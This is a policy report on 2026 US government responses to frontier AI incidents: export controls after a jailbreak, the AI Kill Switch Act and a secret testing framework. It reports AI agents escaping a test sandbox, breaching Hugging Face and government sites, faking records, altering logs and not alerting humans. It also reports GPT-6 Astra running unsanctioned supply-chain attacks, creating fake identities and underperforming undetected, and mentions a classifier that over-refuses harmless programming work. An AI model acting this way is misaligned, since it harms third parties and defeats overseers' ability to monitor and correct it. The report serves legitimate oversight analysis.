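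With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for the cases in between. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do the same work, so Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point. An official who had that score on 12 June would at least have had a basis for argument.

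### How the controls ended

Three of Anthropic's technical staff were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, including Logan Graham, who had demonstrated Mythos Preview to Congress in May. Officials also planned meetings with the CIA and the President's science adviser. Personal relations had made matters worse, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick while Amodei kept out of the talks, which helped reduce the friction.

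On 26 June, Lutnick sent Brown a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention any change for Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. Officials could check each organisation on the list, but Fable 5 was open to anyone, and only the disputed safeguards kept its users from using the underlying model's hacking skill.

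On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the administration's request, without any licence requirement, and called the limit a short-term step toward a wider release.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming work, so defenders who already found Fable 5 too cautious now get more refusals.

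Lutnick's third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. He based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on the release of current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned the day after the letter.

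Anthropic announced its own, longer list of commitments:

- For models that clearly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
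- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Much of this resembles the early access that developers can offer under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic now risks a new licence requirement if it stops cooperating. Other developers can infer that they face a similar risk, and the executive order's disclaimer of licensing does not protect them from it. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, S&P Global reported.

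### Acting fast without a procedure

The department had a case for acting within a day. A jailbreak of a public model can spread in hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months. Anthropic says Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. The department could reverse a temporary ban, as it did, but nobody can take back stolen data. Officials also had good reason to keep the details from the public while the jailbreak still worked. But if Anthropic's account is right, they also withheld them from Anthropic, the only company that could fix the problem.

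The order also fit the danger poorly. Its terms left American criminals free to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the users the order covered from the rest. Defenders lost the model too. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and IAPP quotes their complaint that he had "taken the best models away from defenders". Allied governments that used Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems were cut off without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that France's president said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

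Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that the order contradicted Trump's national security memorandum of a week earlier. Trump had insisted in the memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, but his Commerce Secretary had now made a company do much the same to America's allies.

Other critics objected to the lack of any procedure. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the settlement left no published standard for what had triggered the ban or what had satisfied the government. It feared that companies would share less about their models' weaknesses if candour could lead to a recall. Many people also suspected a grudge, because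 the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did little to dispel that suspicion when he celebrated the order online. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), however, quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the trouble. He wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you describe your product as a munition.

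*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes giving a statutory agency 72 hours to check a specific claim against tests it had already run on the model. The agency could then order a temporary remedy proportionate to the danger, and would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, subject to court review. The law would also require it to release unclassified findings. For a narrow jailbreak, the remedy might be a repair and closer monitoring while the model stayed on sale.

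Rasser's plan would not necessarily have settled the matter sooner, because the June ban ended in less time than he would allow for the written decision. But under his plan, someone other than Amazon, Anthropic or a cabinet secretary would have tested the claim before customers lost access to Fable 5. The drawback is that a dangerous model could stay online for up to three days while the agency checked. Rasser also distinguishes between two things Congress would have to create, a body able to judge the evidence and a legal power to act on its findings. CAISI is a weak version of such a body, and in June the government relied on export law for the power to act.

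Anthropic supported giving the government power to block dangerous models. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that such tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. While shutting down Fable 5, the company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law of the kind Amodei described would also have let the government stop Fable 5, provided an independent tester had first found the danger, although Sacks has long accused Anthropic of stirring up fear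 to obtain rules that suit it.

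## The summer 2026 incidents: what governments were told, and when

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a long series of actions with little human oversight. The agents were taking a hacking test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to notice. Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more cases in which agents had reached outside systems, including some that belonged to governments, during training or testing.

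### The Hugging Face breach

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report of August, the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which carried out most of the activity. From 8 July, agents used a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in a software service inside the test environment to reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into part of its production systems, using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in the company's own software.

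Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous agent ran the whole attack, that the company did not know which model the agent used, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers.

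OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later added that the company had never intended to release the prototype.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier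 response.

In September an independent researcher found that OpenAI agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than the company's report described.

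### Governments and other organisations

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got past the access limits on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. The company said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the incident while investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, so the company probably did not know about it before 20 July.

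Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April.

The cases involving US government agencies became public on 25 September and were much less serious. OpenAI's agents had collected public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. One agent used login details it had found online to get publicly available Census data, and others posted public SEC data on an online forum. OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach.

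Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, had been investigating independently. It found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government sites in five states, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems by accident.

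By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company generally withholds their names and lets them decide whether to go public. Hindustan Times also lists Google and Meta among the developers whose agents were involved in such incidents, but gives no dates.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | Delay |
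|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; no date known for OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days from the start of the breach to OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Probably after 20 July | 10 September | Between 10 and 25 September | 84 days from event to notice |
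| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic did not answer when members of Congress asked | 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest tests to disclosure |
| OpenAI and US government sites | Summer | During the review that followed the July breach | In the weeks before the disclosure | 25 September | Unknown, because the events have no exact dates |

If OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion no earlier than 20 July, the intrusion had gone unnoticed for at least 32 days, and the company then knew about it for at most 52 days before telling Australia. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, and a legal deadline could have shortened the second. Hindustan Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted some disclosures had come later than the company wanted and said it was dealing with the most severe cases first.

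OpenAI was quickest with the Hugging Face breach, the only case in which the victim had already gone public and called the police. The breach was also the most severe, which may partly explain the speed. But The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had published them.

### Who in Washington heard from the company

No general federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to report these incidents to the government. The reporting duty Biden imposed had ended in January 2025, and Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to share their models. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) says a formal duty to disclose AI incidents "does not currently exist". A company could still have a narrower duty, for example under a contract with an agency.

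The FBI heard about the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI realized it was involved, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face had reported the attack but could not identify the attacker, so federal investigators spent some days looking into what might have been the work of a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official told Reuters that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, the report as carried by CNA, does not specify who briefed Kratsios or when. Altman visited the White House the following week. According to Reuters reporter Rozen, OpenAI said he discussed the government's planned voluntary tests and the company's upcoming models.

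Members of Congress relied on public sources. On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites OpenAI's blog post and stories in WIRED, Reuters and Business Insider. The subcommittee oversees CISA, but the letter contains no information from CISA or any other agency.

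Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency. Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply did not name any. OpenAI may still have told someone in government, since somebody had briefed Kratsios. Anthropic did not answer a similar question, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

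Anthropic's silence is more surprising because it had promised to report security risks to the government. It made that promise when the export controls ended, a month before its disclosure. A break-in by the company's own test agents would seem to be such a risk. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department has said publicly that the company reported the breaches to the department.

The agencies in the September disclosure were somewhat better informed. OpenAI said it had notified them "in recent weeks", and the SEC confirmed it was in contact with the company. OpenAI was still investigating the attempted hack at the Education Department when Transluce published its findings, so that department may have learned the details from outsiders.

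### The letters and the Senate investigation

Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to both companies on 10 August. They asked for detailed logs of what the agents did and a count of how often models had acted outside their permitted limits. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its published reports and an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

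Those reports added that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined in the attack. Some had faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs, and none had alerted a human. But OpenAI had chosen the reviewers and set the limits of their work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Casar gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the events of May, when the agents first reached the internet.

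Casar called both companies' replies insufficient and asked for full answers by 15 September. He still wanted to know whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, as one of Reuters' sources claimed, and what had happened to the data and credentials the agents took.

On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He accused OpenAI of redacting important details and called its decision to keep testing after seeing problems "reckless", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that he gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day, objecting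 to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit than earlier ones (Blumenthal, 2026).

All of this came weeks after the event, and the members were asking for facts that a reporting law would have specified in advance. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and plan to have developers and outside experts brief members.

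### What testing before release would have missed

Under Executive Order 14409, the government's early access to a model depends on a planned release to trusted partners, but OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. A company could therefore comply with the order and run its most capable model for months without any official seeing it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, did go to outside users, and officials could have learned something from testing it. The UK AI Security Institute had found that the model could sustain long, multi-step cyber operations, as OpenAI noted in its announcement. Officials can learn from such a result what the model can do, but not that a service inside the developer's test environment has a flaw, or that the staff on call will let a test continue after an alert.

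Government testers could have been reassured if they had tried only the finished product. OpenAI says the protections in its products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe, but those protections were off during the test. Government testers often work without them too, so their test environments need to be at least as secure as a developer's.

Requiring developers to report incidents would partly close this gap. Officials would have evidence of what has gone wrong inside companies, including with models nobody outside has used, and could look for the same weakness elsewhere. But developers can report only what they have noticed. Requiring them to report every odd action by an agent would also make the serious cases hard to find, since most of the activity OpenAI has reviewed involved routine research on public web pages.

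The start of the reporting period matters as much as its length. If a rule covering internal tests had given OpenAI 15 days to report, and the period had begun around 26 May, when a team saw agents on the internet, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach. If the period had begun with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If it had begun on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. Only the earliest date would have given officials a chance to prevent the breach, and at that point the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

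### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, sets a fifteen-day deadline. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary would run the scheme through the director of CISA.

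The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update both definitions every year.

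Covered companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by a system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

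If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, he or she may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

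A company that violates the act, for example by filing a report late, could be penalized up to $2 million a day. The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. A company that corrects a trivial violation within 30 days pays no penalty.

The bill is much closer to a proper procedure than the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June, because it defines the grounds for an order and gives the company a way to contest it. But it would not have applied to Fable 5, because Amazon's jailbreak had led to no known incident on the bill's list.

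The public would learn little from the reports. Under the bill, federal and state freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress only after issuing an order.

### The exclusion for structured testing

The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The drafters probably did not know about the breach, which may explain why the bill's text fits it so badly. The sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill, and press accounts, including Nairametrics', describe the bill as a response to it.

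An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense for ordinary tests, since developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and should not have to report every instance. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Without the exclusion, the breach would fit the bill's list of covered incidents fairly well, because the agents tried to alter logs and pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended.

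Under the bill's present wording, OpenAI would have a stronger argument than the Secretary over whether the testing exclusion applies. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and another company's production systems are clearly not one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on the test's questions when they entered Hugging Face.

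The exclusion also makes an odd distinction between training and testing. Some of the agents that tried to get around OpenAI's controls in May were in training runs, which may not count as tests. The company might therefore have to report an agent that escaped during training but not one that escaped during an evaluation and did more damage.

The bill's definition of a covered company is also unclear. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered systems are those offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the prototype would not meet it because it had earned nothing. Neither would GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached its first customers in June 2026 and so had no revenue in 2025. Every new model would then be exempt in the year of its release. If the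 test applies to all of a company's large models together, OpenAI is covered, but the text leaves unclear which reading is right. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the prototype either.

Congress could fix much of this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment and by covering models that a company uses internally. Even then, a shutdown order would have come too late to help Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended at least a week before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

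Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that such a power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is a strong argument against the emergency order but a weaker one against the duty to report. The companies' voluntary efforts did not catch the agents in May, which weakens his argument about competition on safety.

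The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

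## The unpublished testing framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 August 2026, four days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, a White House official said the administration had finished its voluntary hacking tests for AI models. Trump's June order had set a deadline of 1 August. Officials planned to explain the tests to developers the next day but have not published them. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI says it submitted Astra for government review. The government has not published its findings.

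### The meeting of 4 August

The tests measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests on 4 August and, according to The Information, also invited OpenAI and Google. Those three companies and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, although the scheme depends on their cooperation. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. If so, it may largely continue the work CAISI was doing under its own agreements.

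The White House later said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Semafor column. Google and Meta probably also took part in the discussions, but no attendance list is public. Officials are asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to the same column. In the executive order, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so either the framework changed that end point or the column gives a simplified version of the rule.

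Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, said the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost AI software. This would keep the number of tests manageable for agencies with few staff. But it would leave out Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which completed a full simulated network attack in one of ten runs. It may also leave out cheap American models, which an attacker can run many more times for the same money. An exemption based on price would fit badly with an order that starts from measured hacking ability, unless "lower-cost" just means weaker.

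### What stayed secret

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework's contents, the people who had seen it and its starting date were undisclosed. Homeland Security Newswire, relying on an Axios report of 4 August, wrote in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the test criteria, the names of the covered companies and trusted partners, and the reasons for any result were also undisclosed. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that nothing obliged the government to release results or say who had taken part.

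The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The National Cyber Director's office then refused to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The May draft of the executive order leaked in full, but the framework seems not to have.

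The government has not published a list of companies that have joined the framework. OpenAI is the clearest case, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted Astra for review. Anthropic probably takes part too, since it promised government testers early access when the export controls on its models ended. Google, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI, but they signed those in May, before the framework existed.

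### How OpenAI rated and restricted Astra

OpenAI judges its own models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a user gives it only a general goal.

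OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to test the model's abilities with "relevant government agencies" and some safety organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

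OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release on 3 September, describes the main evidence. The company's security experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of a hardened operating system.

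Irregular, a private laboratory that tests how well AI models can hack, found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, which uses real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Most of the published detail concerns the simpler tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

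Irregular's result seems somewhat inconsistent with a rating that depends on attacks against hardened systems. The set-up may explain the difference, because OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for a total of 41 hours with up to 64 helper agents. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently.

OpenAI released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted. In the company's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that show a flaw is real. Daybreak Blue, the version for verified defenders, completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks on a customer's own network, the ordinary version completed 7.4 per cent of requests and Daybreak Blue 76.9 per cent. Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which lies outside the programme's purpose.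 At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work; wider access through Daybreak Blue was to follow.

### What American officials saw before the release

Altman held talks at the White House in late July, and on 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies. CBS News also reported Altman's statement that the company had submitted Astra. These facts suggest that officials had access to the model before its release, but they do not establish which agency tested it, for how long, or whether the agency got a version without safeguards. It is also not public whether the Director of the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model.

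A review under the new framework could have lasted a full 30 days before 3 September only if access began on 4 August, the day of the White House meeting. If access began after OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, officials had at most 27 days. Either length would comply with the order. CAISI could also have seen an earlier version under its own agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September name no American agency and mention no request for changes. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it attributes the delays to its own policy and to what it learned from the Hugging Face breach. Its leadership decided, on the advice of an internal committee, that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The system card's chapter on cyber capability describes Irregular's tests but none by an American agency. Officials may have made private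 requests, but nothing public shows whether they did.

On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously. A model that runs all day with access to a user's accounts can do more damage than one that answers single questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework requires a new review for such agents or whether testing the underlying model is enough.

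Even less is public about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI limited to selected partners on 26 June at the administration's request and released publicly in July. Officials influenced who received the model first for up to five weeks, but they have not explained what they wanted to check or what made them comfortable with a wider release. The framework was not ready until August, so any American test before the release must have taken place under CAISI's existing agreement or a private arrangement.

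### Does this amount to approval before release?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration's practice already amounts to approval before release. If that is right, developers wait for officials to agree before releasing a model and expect trouble if they release it without agreement.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the claim. OpenAI announced it two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic. A developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would have good reason to treat a White House request as more than a request, whatever the executive order says about licensing.

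The evidence from Astra is weaker. OpenAI says the decision to release Astra was its own. Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create.

On the public evidence, Transformer's claim goes too far. Officials expect to see the strongest American models early, and they can make it hard for developers to refuse. But there is no known case of a developer keeping a finished model from all outside users because officials withheld consent. The claim could still be right about Astra, since outsiders could not have told a private request to wait until September from the voluntary delay OpenAI described. A real approval system would also need a standard and a recorded decision, which would let a developer challenge a refusal.

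### What Britain published

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that many other programs use, so that the victims install the harmful code themselves. "Unsanctioned" means that nobody had asked the model to attack those targets.

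The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra ran such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. AISI tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures describe the model's own tendencies without the product's safeguards.

OpenAI had presented Astra as its best-behaved model so far. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, it had given models a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Both results can be correct, because a model may avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another in a different setting. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliable behaviour elsewhere.

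*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that the system card already described independent tests in which Astra attempted supply chain attacks and created fake identities. These were probably AISI's tests. According to Socket, OpenAI left them out of its launch announcement. AISI published its own post 25 days after the release, too late for the first customers but early enough for others to take the finding into account.

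From a success rate, readers can learn how often the attack worked in simulation, but not how to carry one out. They also can't learn whether OpenAI changed Astra in response, or whether AISI thought the model fit for release. AISI has no power to stop a release, so publishing is one of its few ways to influence developers and their customers.

UK AISI has also published a technical report on a failure in its own testing. While it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs, some agents acted outside the networks they had permission to attack. AISI promised more information as its investigation continued. OpenAI, apparently describing the same exercise, counts 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. American testers who also give agents live access face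 the same danger, but under the unpublished framework the public might never hear of an accident.

### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Public tests of hacking ability become less reliable over time because the flaws they use can end up in models' training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the browser test on which Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent in July. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because Astra's training data included old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, well-documented flaw in the same software and used that to run its own code. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 flaws that became public only between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Such a replacement also starts to become less reliable once it is published.

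A developer that knows the tasks could also train a model to fail them. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, OpenAI's monitors did not detect it. A dishonest developer could keep a model below the government's threshold this way, but the model would first have to recognise the test, which is harder when the tasks are secret.

A government that published complete test logs could also give attackers a working method against software that millions of people use. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's replacement test, and found more in the browser and the operating system. OpenAI withheld the names of most of the affected products while their makers worked on fixes.

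The NSA has further reasons for secrecy because it may base tasks on methods it has seen foreign hackers use or uses itself, and publishing a task could reveal those methods. The Semafor column argues that the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start on what is coming, for attack as well as defence, and that officials would want to keep this private anyway.

Developers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI let private testers see which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request. This helped them find weak points quickly, and it would help an attacker just as much. Developers could decline to take part if they feared that officials would publish such details.

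### Reasons to publish

Most of these arguments concern the tasks, the logs and the developer's confidential details, and do not explain why the whole framework should be secret. Homeland Security Newswire accepts that officials must withhold anything that would help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It argues that outside evaluations are meant to tell people whether a developer's safety claims are sound. A government test cannot help a hospital decide whether to use Astra if the hospital's managers never learn the result.

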